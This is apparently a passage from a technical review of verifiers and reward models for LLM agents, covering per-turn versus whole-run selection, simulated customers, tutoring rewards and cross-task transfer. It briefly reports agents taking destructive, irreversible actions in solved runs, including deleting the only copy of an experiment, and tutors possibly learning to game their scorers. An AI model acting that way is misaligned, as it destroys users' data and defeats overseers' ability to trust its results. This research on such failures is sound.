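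A stronger model can also write the labels. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model read complete successful runs and label each action as critical, exploratory or noisy. Actions that reduce uncertainty without directly advancing the task count as exploratory rather than noisy. The labelling model had access to each run's outcome, which should make labelling easier than it was for the judges in TRAVERSE. The verifier trained on these labels had to predict each action's label before the action ran. Its F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 70.5%, compared with 59.9% for the best frontier model. But the test labels were produced in a similar way, so the score partly reflects agreement with the labelling model.

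### Choosing at each turn or at the end

A step verifier can also choose what the agent does next. The agent proposes several actions and runs only the one the verifier picks. In the earlier 20-step task, each step goes right 95% of the time and a whole run succeeds 36% of the time. At least one of three runs succeeds 74% of the time, so a verifier choosing among three finished runs can't do better than that. If a perfect verifier chose among three independent proposals at every step, the agent would succeed over 99% of the time.

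Real verifiers perform far worse than this, partly because a model's proposals often share the same mistake. The verifier must also judge a command before seeing what it does. If it prevented only half of the mistakes, the agent would succeed 60% of the time, less often than if a perfect verifier chose among three finished runs.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026). They used two untrained selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both stronger than the agents they guided. The table combines the two selectors' success rates and gives turns and tokens per attempt.

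| Agent | Actions proposed per turn | Success (%) | Turns | Output tokens, relative to one proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3 | 70 | 1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9 | 41 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7 | 34 to 37 | 5.6 to 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5 | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8 | 40 | 5.2 to 5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2 | 34 | 8.2 to 8.7 |

The agents finished in about half as many turns. The selectors tended to choose actions that edited files or ran tests, and often rejected ones that repeated a failed command. Choosing among finished runs can't change what an agent does during a run. But the gains of three to eight points took as many tokens as several complete runs, and Bhandari and colleagues didn't test how much a verifier could gain by choosing among that many runs instead.

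*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using TMAX agents on TerminalBench-Lite, an easier set of terminal tasks. At each turn, an agent proposed eight actions and a verifier compared them in pairs. Two verifiers were tested: the agent's own model with no extra training, and a copy trained to imitate 117,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Method | Complete runs | TMAX-4B (%) | TMAX-9B (%) | TMAX-27B (%) |
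|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 1 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 71.1 |
| Untrained verifier chooses a finished run | 3 | 34.7 | 55.1 | 73.5 |
| Untrained verifier chooses each action | 1 | 41.5 | 54.8 | 73.1 |
| Trained verifier chooses each action | 1 | 43.9 | 57.1 | 76.2 |
| Trained verifier chooses each action, untrained one chooses a finished run | 3 | 46.9 | 66.3 | 80.6 |

For the 9B agent, the trained verifier of single actions matched the result of choosing among five finished runs with about a third of the tokens. This is the closest to a comparison at equal token use, but it is uneven because only the single-action verifier was trained. With untrained verifiers, the two approaches performed almost equally well for the two larger agents. Combining them worked best, and with the 9B agent it beat choosing among seven finished runs (59.2%) while using fewer tokens.

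The quality of the verifier mattered more than the number of proposals. When the 9B model read all the proposals at once, increasing the number from four to eight raised the agent's success rate only from 49.3% to 51.0%. The same agent reached 68.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol chose from eight proposals. In most of its remaining clear errors, the trained verifier misjudged what a command would do or whether it could run.

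Sun, Chen and colleagues also compared judging each step with judging the whole run, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the prompted verifier for both. It chose either among three actions at every turn or among up to three finished runs. The table shows their results averaged over three Qwen3.5 agents. The benchmarks use different measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | No verifier | Choosing each action | Choosing a finished run |
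|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 35.5 | 39.5 | 41.9 |
| DeepSearchQA (web search) | 65.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 27.1 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 34.1 | 37.2 | 38.4 |
| Doc2Repo (building a repository) | 32.5 | 39.7 | 34.5 |
| NL2Repo (building a repository) | 15.8 | 19.1 | 16.2 |

Choosing among finished runs worked better on search, probably because the verifier could compare complete answers and the evidence for them. Choosing each action worked better on building repositories, where an early design choice can affect everything after it. Most of that advantage came from the smaller agents, and the 35-billion-parameter agent scored the same both ways on Doc2Repo. Both approaches used the same number of candidates but not the same number of tokens, so the table doesn't show which takes less compute.

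A step verifier can also correct actions. In the same study, the trained model rewrites any action it labels noisy, along with the reasoning behind it. For the largest agent, this raised the average score to 48.8, compared with 45.6 for choosing a finished run. When the model instead rewrote randomly selected actions at the same overall rate, the agent kept less than half of the improvement on the three benchmarks tested, so the model's judgements about which actions to rewrite were useful.

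### Which one to use

Judging finished runs is usually better when the environment is easy to copy and the result is easy to inspect, as in most bug fixing. Tests supply the outcome labels, and the verifier can read what every command actually did and recognise a run that failed gradually. Judging each action before it is taken makes more sense when a weak agent faces a long task and a much better verifier is available. It can also help with tasks the agent almost never completes, because there may be no successful run to choose. On one set of 23 difficult programming tasks, Kang and colleagues' 9B agent succeeded in one of 69 runs on its own and in five with the trained verifier, though these numbers are very small.

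When there is only one copy of the environment, choosing each action may be the only option. Bhandari and colleagues give the example of an agent working on someone's own computer, where nobody can run eight attempts and keep the best. An outcome label can also miss harm done along the way. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The run still counted as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, of which 75% were irreversible and none were necessary. Between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them.

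Ordinary step labels wouldn't reliably prevent this either. The annotators marked 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because deleting someone's data doesn't necessarily stop the agent from completing its task. A verifier meant to block harmful commands would need separate labels for harm.

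## Can a verifier be trained for conversations with people?

Tests can label every attempt by a coding agent, and the agent can try again on a fresh copy of the repository. Most conversations with people can't be checked or repeated this way. If someone wants help choosing a holiday or understanding fractions, no program can check whether the help was good. A company also can't ask a customer to hold the same conversation sixteen times so that a verifier can pick the best one.

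Researchers mostly avoid the repetition problem by using a user simulator, a language model that plays the customer from a written brief. The simulator can hold the same conversation as often as needed, so researchers can sample attempts, label them and train on them as before. Deciding what should count as success is harder.

### Checking the database

The easiest conversations to label are those that should change a record. *τ*-bench, a widely used customer service benchmark, has an agent handle shop orders and airline bookings for a simulated customer. *Counsel* (2026) explains that the benchmark compares the final database with a known goal state and checks that the agent gave the customer any required information, such as a price. The agent can take any route to the goal, but the final database must match the goal state exactly. According to *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling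 Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), the benchmark compares hashes, short codes computed from the data.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for phones, where the customer has to act too. The simulated customer has a simulated phone and can restart it or turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. Each task combines small faults, and each fault comes with code that causes it, code that fixes it and code that checks the result. Fifteen groups of faults produce 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. Combining faults this way produces the many labelled tasks that a verifier needs with little manual work.

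A correct database doesn't guarantee a satisfied customer, however. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 *τ*-bench tasks and then rated the results. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. About two-thirds of the customers were therefore satisfied whether or not the check passed, so a verifier that predicted the check perfectly would give almost no information about their opinion.

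The customers aren't necessarily right, either. They can't see the database, so they may think they got a refund that never went through. An agent can also break company policy to grant a refund, which pleases the customer but fails the check. This version of the benchmark also has known errors in its tasks and scoring, which probably explain some of the disagreement. A company would need to decide which kind of success it wants before training a verifier, and it may well want both.

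### When a language model supplies the label

A realistic database with working tools takes a long time to build. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) at PayPal cite AppWorld, a benchmark that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. They replaced the database with language models and a written scenario for each task.

In one scenario, a customer with a $100 balance wants to look at running shoes but not buy any yet, and always adds $200 when the balance is too low. The expected final state is a balance of $300 and no purchases. One model simulates the customer and others simulate the tools. After each tool call, a state tracker reads the whole record so far and infers what a real database would contain. At the end, a judge compares this inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

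The paper reports over 90% agreement between people and the judge. By a stricter measure, two experts and the judge all gave the same verdict on 82.7% of a sample of 50 conversations. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge instead, GPT-5's success rate fell from 85.8% to 75.8%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 65.6% to 53.8%. The ranking of the five agents tested stayed the same, which is good enough for a leaderboard. But a verifier learns from individual labels, and these drops suggest that a different judge would change about a tenth of them.

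Chuang and colleagues used the labels to train agents. Qwen3-30B succeeded in 1,078 of its 1,570 conversations in the training scenarios. Fine-tuning it on those successes raised its score on new scenarios only from 65.6% to 67.1%, while fine-tuning it on GPT-5's successes raised the score to 77.3%. The team discarded the 492 failed conversations, as in STaR. The V-STaR recipe would use both the failures and the successes to train a verifier, but the team didn't train one.

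### Scoring one tool call at a time

Another option is to label single replies. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of verifiers called ToolRM this way in *One Model to Critique Them All*. They cut tool-use conversations from seven public datasets at each of the agent's messages and had five models write alternatives to that message. They then used a fixed rule to compare the tool calls in each alternative with those in the original.

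An alternative scores zero if it makes the wrong number of calls or repeats one. Otherwise, each original call is matched with the most similar call to the same tool, and

similarity = arguments that are identical / all argument names used in either call

The reply's score is the average over the original calls. If the original books a flight by number, date and seat, and the alternative gets only the seat wrong, the alternative scores 2/3.

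Li and colleagues built 30,000 pairs of replies to train ToolRM, with one reply in each pair scoring higher than the other. ToolRM reads both replies, writes an assessment and picks one, and is rewarded during reinforcement learning for picking the higher-scoring reply. The team first had the model score each reply separately, but it learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data without analysing the replies.

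On a set of 823 tool-use problems, choosing among 16 replies with ToolRM gained 3.2 points over taking a single reply. The same model without training gained 1.9 points. On a test built from multi-turn tasks, training raised accuracy from 33.5% to 52.1%. The verifier must choose correctly with the replies in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing model, got 59.8%, but it scores each reply separately, so guessing would get it 50%.

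The rule's biggest weakness for conversations is that it doesn't score wording. If the original message contains no tool call, every alternative without one gets full marks, even if it is rude or untrue. Labels from such a turn teach only whether to call a tool, so they don't help an agent calm an angry customer or explain a policy.

### Learning from what users do next

Real users leave only patchy evidence of how a conversation went. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier, which they call a critic, on 38,241 conversations between programmers and OpenHands coding agents. They split the conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished.

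A star rating might seem an obvious label, but users may click by accident, judge by first impressions or discover a bug days later. Whether the project accepted the code is also a crude measure, because several conversations can contribute to one submission, and the programmer may have repaired the agent's work before submitting it. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured code survival:

survival = lines from the segment still in the accepted code / lines the segment added or changed

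If an agent writes 80 lines and the programmer replaces 20 of them, survival is 0.75. This measure is imperfect, since bad code can survive when nobody reads it closely. Only 4% of segments have a survival label, and 6% have an acceptance label.

To learn from the rest, the team defined 24 features visible in the transcript. Thirteen are faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, including its mood and whether it corrects the agent or asks it to undo the work. The other two record technical failures. OpenAI's o3 marked these features without seeing the outcomes.

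The critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learns to predict the features and the outcome together. It learns the features from every segment, but the outcome only from the labelled ones. It reads each segment without the user's next message, so it has to learn which kinds of work lead to complaints. Wang and colleagues added 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, the coding tasks described earlier.

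The table shows the AUC for code survival in real conversations and the success rate when each critic chose among eight runs per issue from SWE-bench Verified.

| Critic's training | AUC, real conversations | Best-of-8, selected issues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | 0.50 | 57.9 |
| SWE-Gym runs only | 0.45 | 45.6 |
| Real outcomes, no features | 0.65 | 63.6 |
| Features; success means all code survived | 0.69 | 73.8 |
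| Features; success means at least half survived | 0.54 | 72.1 |
| Features; predicts the exact share that survived | 0.51 | 45.6 |

Training on real conversations mattered. The critic trained only on SWE-Gym was no better than chance on real conversations and worse than chance at selection. The evidence for the features is mixed. They helped selection in two of the three versions, but they improved the AUC on real conversations in only one, and by just 0.04. When the label was acceptance of the code, adding the features lowered the AUC from 0.64 to 0.58.

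The best-of-8 figures cover only the 148 of 500 issues where at least one run succeeded and at least one failed. Leaving out the others is reasonable, because no selector could change their results, but it makes the gain look larger. The 15.9-point gain amounts to about 24 issues, or less than five points on the whole benchmark. Perfect selection would score 100% on this subset, so the critic recovered 38% of the possible gain.

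The eight runs also came from two agents, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. When the critic chose among four runs from one agent, it gained 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The gain was larger when it chose among all eight. Having more candidates could explain part of that, but part may come from the critic recognising which agent tends to do better on an issue. The features did make the critic more dependable across agents. Without them, it gained 7.0 points for Sonnet but lost 8.1 for Opus.

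Wang and colleagues also tested early stopping, where the agent makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first that scores above 0.5. They report a gain of 17.7 points over random selection with an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight, which is surprisingly high for so few attempts. If 57.9% of attempts succeed, 1.35 attempts contain about 0.78 successes on average, so even a perfect rule could hardly exceed 78%. The reported gain would mean 75.6%, close to that limit, although the critic's AUC on SWE-bench is only 0.62. The critic trained only on SWE-Gym also gained 12.9 points from early stopping, despite its poor selections. The early-stopping test may have used a different baseline.

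The gains in selection and early stopping come from SWE-bench tasks, which consist of a single request, with no user to answer questions or change their mind. For real conversations, the main evidence is the AUC of 0.69. A verifier with that AUC is better than chance but would often rank a bad piece of work above a good one.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou and colleagues had people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent passed the database check in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one.

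One reason is that simulated customers help the agent too much. A real customer might ask about a return and mention only a first name, while a simulated one may supply the full name, email address, order number and date in its first message. Simulated customers are also more patient when the agent makes a mistake. The table compares the share of messages with each trait when GPT-4o played the customer.

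| Trait | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| Polite wording | 49.0 | 15.3 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 14.6 | 7.3 |
| Tries a different approach | 19.1 | 8.4 |

More capable models don't reliably simulate customers more realistically. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Four models fine-tuned to play users or sound human scored lower, from 46.9 to 67.2. When the prompt described how simulators differ from people, some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

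The people in this study were also playing a role, and they came from one mostly English-speaking US population. Customers with their own money at stake might be even less patient, so the true gap could be larger.

Simulators can also make a task impossible by not following their instructions. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The simulator made errors in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones, and about 12% of the conversations in each had an error that prevented success. Only 6% had such an error in phone support, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do. If a verifier were trained on these conversations, its training data would include good work labelled as failure. With a newer model as the customer, Chuang and colleagues attributed failure to the user in 3.6% of conversations. It therefore seems easier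 to make a simulator follow its instructions than to make it behave like a person.

### What a verifier can do during a live conversation

A verifier can choose an agent's next message to a real customer. The agent drafts several messages and sends only the one with the highest score, much as Sun and colleagues' agents proposed three actions and carried out one. The verifier can't choose among finished conversations, because the customer would have to repeat the same conversation several times.

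The verifier has to score a message before seeing the reply. Its target should therefore be the average chance of success over the replies the customer might give:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(o | s, a) · V(s, a, o)

Here, s is the conversation so far, a is the draft message, o is a possible reply, and V is the chance of success after that reply.

An airline agent might ask a customer for either a booking code or a surname and flight date. If 60% of customers can find the code, and the agent succeeds with 90% of them but only 30% of the others, asking for the code works 66% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3). Asking for the surname and flight date is better if every customer knows them and the agent then succeeds 75% of the time. But simulated customers usually have their details ready. A verifier trained on customers who always know the code would estimate a 90% chance of success for asking for it, and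 would wrongly prefer that question for real customers.

A verifier can also predict a conversation's outcome before it ends. Researchers can train it on labelled conversations cut off at different turns, using the final outcome as the target. Precog-RM, from Gill and colleagues, predicts outcomes partway through *τ²*-bench runs, stopping 45% of them early with 84% accuracy, but it needs labelled runs of the same task.

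The most practical use of such an estimate may be to decide when to bring in a person. If a failed conversation costs F, a handover costs H, and the person would solve the problem, handing over is cheaper when

p < 1 − H / F

where p is the agent's chance of success. With a failure costing $30 and a handover costing $6, the agent should hand over whenever p is below 0.8, before taking any action that can't be undone.

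This rule needs scores that match real success rates. The agent succeeds 77.8% of the time with the most lenient simulator, but only 63.6% of the time with people. If a verifier trained with that simulator gave scores about 14 points too high throughout, a conversation with a true 0.7 chance of success would score 0.84, and the customer would stay with the agent. A company could correct the scores with a modest number of labelled conversations with real customers, which is much easier than collecting enough to train the verifier from scratch.

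The agent can't solve some phone support tasks in *τ²*-bench, so the labels also have to count transferring the customer to a person as the right action in those tasks. If the training data counted every transfer as a failure, the verifier would learn to discourage the agent from asking for help. But a transfer would achieve little if the request breaks company policy, because a person couldn't grant it either.

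### Conversations without tools

Some conversations end in a result that can be checked even without a database. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) splits a problem with a known answer into pieces, reveals them to the model over several turns, and checks the final answer. It also rewards the model for declining to answer problems that can't be solved. In *τ-Rec* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026), a customer seeking shopping advice reveals requirements during the conversation, and a program checks the recommended product against the catalogue.

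The best model in *τ-Rec* succeeded on about 57% of single attempts, and it succeeded in all four attempts on about 35% of tasks. If every task were equally hard, it would succeed in all four attempts on only 11% of them. Some tasks must therefore be reliably easy for the model and others very hard, which leaves fewer tasks with the mix of successes and failures that verifier training needs. These methods also work only when the right answer is fixed in advance. A question like whether to change careers has no such answer, and it could take years to find out whether the advice was good.

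When a conversation has no checkable ending, researchers usually train on judgements of quality. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) trains a model to separate suitable replies from deliberately bad ones, such as replies that repeat the previous turn or misunderstand the user. *PEER* (2025) trains a reward model for emotional support conversations that scores the reasoning behind each reply and whether the reply is at least as good as a reference. Both models can catch poor replies, but their training labels don't record whether the person was helped.

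Tutoring is a better test, because a student's answers give some evidence of learning. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored possible tutor messages with

score = λy + (1 − λ)r

where y is the predicted chance that the student's next answer will be correct, r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.5. The rating is there partly to stop the tutor from asking trivially easy questions. The model that predicts y had an AUC of 0.76. Scarlatos and colleagues paired messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and used DPO to train a tutor based on Llama 3.1 8B.

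The average predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% after a message from this tutor, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors in the dataset. GPT-4o rated this tutor's teaching 9.37 out of 10 and its own 9.40. But the same predictor and rater had supplied the training scores, so the tutor may only have learned to write messages that they score highly. No real students took part, and GPT-3.5 played the students even in the original dialogues.

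Later tutoring work scores whole conversations. *PEARL* (2026) trains a reward model that judges a complete dialogue on correctness, teaching and emotional support, and has teachers compare the resulting tutors without knowing which is which. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) uses an untrained judge that gives a conversation one point for each of five qualities, such as encouraging active learning. Both use simulated students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with real students is difficult at scale, but simulated ones don't easily reproduce how people improve with practice.

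*StudentSim* (2026) trains a student simulator on records of real students and uses it to reward a tutor. Expert raters found this tutor more accurate and more personal than one rewarded by a simulator that was only prompted. This is some evidence that training the simulator on real behaviour produces a better tutor, though expert ratings of a lesson don't measure what the student learned.

The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) describes a trade-off between frequent rewards, which are easy to learn from but also easy to exploit, and delayed outcomes, which are closer to real learning but noisier. It cites one five-month high school trial that measured learning directly, with a final exam taken without AI help. Students did better on the exam when a system chose their practice problems according to their progress than when they followed a fixed sequence. An exam like this would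 be a good outcome label for a tutoring verifier, but it gives only one result per student after months of lessons and can't show which of the tutor's messages helped.

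## Does a verifier carry over to tasks and models it was not trained on?

A company that trains a verifier on its coding agent's bug fixes will probably replace the agent within months, and may also want to use the verifier for other work. How well the verifier carries over can depend on whether the problems, the model attempting them, or the kind of task changes. Researchers test nearly every verifier on new problems of a familiar kind, which they keep out of training. Another model's attempts can be harder to judge because that model may make different mistakes. Mistakes can look completely different in another kind of task, such as when a verifier trained on maths has to judge agent runs.

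### Between similar datasets

*MASPRM* (2025) trains a step verifier for groups of language models that work on a problem together, and uses it to guide a search over their possible steps. Its results show how much worse a verifier can perform even on problems closely related to those it was trained on. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. LogiQA is a set of logic questions.

| Test | Search without a trained verifier | Verifier from a related dataset | Verifier from the same dataset |
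|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 73.6 (MATH) | 82.9 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 47.9 (GSM8K) | 51.8 |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 69.1 (LogiQA) | 75.2 |
| LogiQA | 36.5 | 41.8 (MMLU) | 45.5 |

The verifier trained on the related dataset kept 54% to 59% of the gain in every case. V-STaR also kept its lead when tested on easy MATH problems instead of GSM8K, though its scores fell.

### AgentRM: three training tasks, nine tests

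Xia and colleagues tested much larger changes. They trained AgentRM on simulated online shopping (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld) and science experiments (ScienceWorld), then tested it on these and six other tasks. Their procedure was:

1. Fine-tune Llama 3 8B on expert runs of about a quarter of the training tasks, so that it sometimes succeeds.
2. On the other tasks, grow a tree of possible runs. Choose a promising point, sample five next actions, and play each different one through to the end.
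3. Use the results to update the values of the earlier points, and repeat this 40 times per task.
4. Train an 8-billion-parameter verifier to predict the value of every point that the search visited at least three times.

The search chooses the action with the highest

V + c · √( ln N_parent / (1 + N) )

where V is the action's estimated value, N is how often the search has tried it, N_parent is how often the search has visited the point before it, and c is 0.5. Suppose the search has visited a point 20 times. One action has a value of 0.6 after 14 visits and another has 0.4 after two. They score 0.82 and 0.90, so the search explores the second action, which it knows less about. New results then enter a running average. If a point has a value of 0.5 from four visits, and three new actions lead to scores of 1, 0 and 1, its value becomes (4 × 0.5 + 2) / 7, or 0.57.

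Xia and colleagues compared this value verifier with two designs that need less compute. One was a likelihood verifier like V-STaR's, trained on 16 complete runs per task without tree search. The other was an 8-billion-parameter model with no verifier training that read the five candidates and picked one. In the table, the agent is Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning. For the single attempt, the agent always chooses the most probable next token, and the other columns show best-of-5 results. Scores are the average percentage of each task completed, except for mazes, where they are success rates.

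| Task | Test problems | Single attempt | Value verifier | Likelihood verifier | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (in training) | 200 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| ALFWorld (in training) | 134 | 51.1 | 67.7 | 61.8 | 59.0 |
| ScienceWorld (in training) | 90 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| BabyAI, instructions in a grid world | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Jericho, text adventures | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
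| PDDL, planning puzzles | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| Mazes | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool queries | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Tool operations | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 41.9 |
| Average | | 52.7 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 52.1 |

The value verifier gained 8.8 points on average and lost points only on the planning puzzles. Weighted by the number of problems, it gained more on the six new tasks (about 9.8 points) than on the three it was trained on (7.8). But two-thirds of the gain on new tasks came from BabyAI, which Xia and colleagues describe as similar to ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The gain on the other five new tasks combined was about 5 points, and the 28-point gain on mazes represents only seven more mazes solved.

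The single attempt is also an awkward baseline, because a random pick from the five candidates could score higher or lower. The untrained judge gained 20 points on mazes, so having several attempts may explain much of the gain there. On the planning puzzles, the value verifier beat the judge by over ten points but did worse than the single attempt, perhaps because the sampled attempts were poor. When the value verifier guided the agent during the run, the score on these puzzles rose to 41.4.

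Removing context lowered the verifier's scores more on unfamiliar tasks. Xia and colleagues also trained a version that read only the agent's actions, without its reasoning or the environment's replies. Its weighted average was about 1.5 points lower on the training tasks and 5.7 points lower on the new ones. On mazes, the score fell from 80.0 to 44.0.

### Judging other models' attempts

Llama 3 8B produced all the runs in the tree search, but Xia and colleagues also had the verifier choose among five attempts by other agents. The last two columns of the table weight each task by its number of test problems.

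| Agent | Single attempt | Best-of-5 | Gain on training tasks | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7 | 61.5 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1 | 59.3 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.4 | 74.9 | 16.2 | 7.0 |

The 70-billion-parameter agent gained 12.6 points by the paper's rounding, more than the 8-billion-parameter one. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that a verifier trained on a weak agent helps stronger agents even more. The 70B agent did gain more on the training tasks, where its ScienceWorld score rose from 51.1 to 78.8, but it gained less than the 8B agent on new tasks. A strong agent's five attempts are also more likely to include a good one, so a larger gain doesn't mean the verifier judges its attempts better.

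A verifier can sharply lower an agent's score when both the agent and the task differ from those it was trained on. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, the score on tool queries fell from 80.0 to 48.3, although the same verifier had improved Llama 3 8B's score on them. This drop is not visible in the average, which rose by 7.2 points.

*MASPRM* found more consistent transfer between models on maths and multiple-choice questions than *SWE-RM* found on coding runs from several models. Its verifier was trained on attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B, then guided a search by Llama 3.2 3B without retraining. This search scored 8.7 to 13.0 points higher than one that relied on Llama's own probabilities.

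### Why training the verifier might generalise better

Xia and colleagues also fine-tuned agents and verifiers on one task at a time. Fine-tuning the agent improved its performance on that task but hurt it on the others, while fine-tuning the verifier mostly improved performance on the others too. They suggest that this is because an agent learns to reproduce particular sequences of actions, whereas their verifier learns to predict a number (regression), which should depend less on the exact wording.

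Regression may not be the full explanation, because AgentRM's likelihood verifier also learned by regression but gained only 2.0 points on average and lost 11.7 on the planning puzzles. The form of the score may matter more. The value verifier outputs a number directly, while the likelihood verifier's score is computed from the probabilities of particular words. Razin and colleagues saw a similar difference in maths, where the likelihood ratio fell almost to chance on text that looked different and the direct scorer did not. But the two AgentRM verifiers also had different training data, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the score's form from the benefit of tree search.

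A simpler explanation is that training a separate verifier leaves the agent's abilities intact. On an unfamiliar task, a verifier that has learned nothing useful picks more or less at random from the agent's normal attempts, whereas a fine-tuned agent may attempt actions that don't exist there. Xia and colleagues saw something similar when an agent trained on ScienceWorld kept to ScienceWorld's actions in BabyAI and did worse.

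The results with reworded commands also fit this explanation. Rewording ALFWorld commands without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "with" with "using" in "clean" commands, cut the success rate of AgentGym, an agent fine-tuned on ALFWorld, from 61.9% to 29.1%. The untuned agent with AgentRM stayed at 54.5%, but it had never been trained on the old wording, so its stability may have little to do with the verifier. A better test would measure how much the verifier improves the same agent's results under each wording.

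### Precog-RM: learning from a few attempts at the new task

Another option is to give the verifier some labelled attempts at each new task. Gill and colleagues, whose simple classifiers needed about 33 labelled runs per task, designed Precog-RM to learn from far fewer. As before, a fixed text encoder turns the actions and observations into numbers, but a small trained network then combines these into a single point for the whole run. For a new task, Precog-RM averages the points of the labelled successes to get one prototype, and those of the failures to get another. If a new run lies at distance d_pass from the first and d_fail from the second, then

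score = exp(−d_pass) / [ exp(−d_pass) + exp(−d_fail) ]

Distances of 1 and 2 give a score of 0.73. The network trains on one task after another, each time using four successes and four failures to classify eight other runs. It doesn't need retraining for a new task, because the labelled runs only set the prototypes.

The table gives the AUC for separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, on tasks that weren't in the training data. BFCL tests function calls over several turns, and in AgentClinic the agent plays a doctor who questions a simulated patient and orders tests.

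| Benchmark | 1 success and 1 failure | 4 of each | 8 of each | Best simple classifier, 8 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ²*-bench | 0.871 | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.874 |
| BFCL | 0.840 | 0.876 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| AgentClinic | 0.713 | 0.784 | 0.805 | 0.765 |

With two runs of each kind, Precog-RM did about as well as the best simple classifier did with eight. Scores were lower on AgentClinic partly because many of its outcomes depend on chance. When Gill and colleagues had the agents repeat only the final diagnosis ten times, 39% to 60% of runs gave both right and wrong answers, depending on the model.

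The next table shows the AUC when the network trains on runs from different models, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Training runs | Tested on DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested on Qwen3-Next-80B | Tested on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model only | 0.827 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| One other model | 0.768 to 0.776 | 0.814 to 0.820 | 0.763 to 0.826 |
| Both other models | 0.801 | 0.868 | 0.837 |
| All three | 0.840 | 0.893 | 0.863 |

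Training on runs from both other models came within about 0.02 of training on the tested model's own runs. A network with random weights still averaged 0.77, because it also received the text encoder's output and the labelled runs. Training on one other model averaged 0.795, only slightly better, so most of the benefit came from adding the second. The second model attempted the same tasks, so the improvement must come from its different runs.

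Transfer between benchmarks failed completely.

| Training runs | Tested on *τ²*-bench | Tested on BFCL | Tested on AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark only | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| One other benchmark | 0.763 to 0.796 | 0.745 to 0.777 | 0.617 to 0.619 |
| Both other benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
| All three | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

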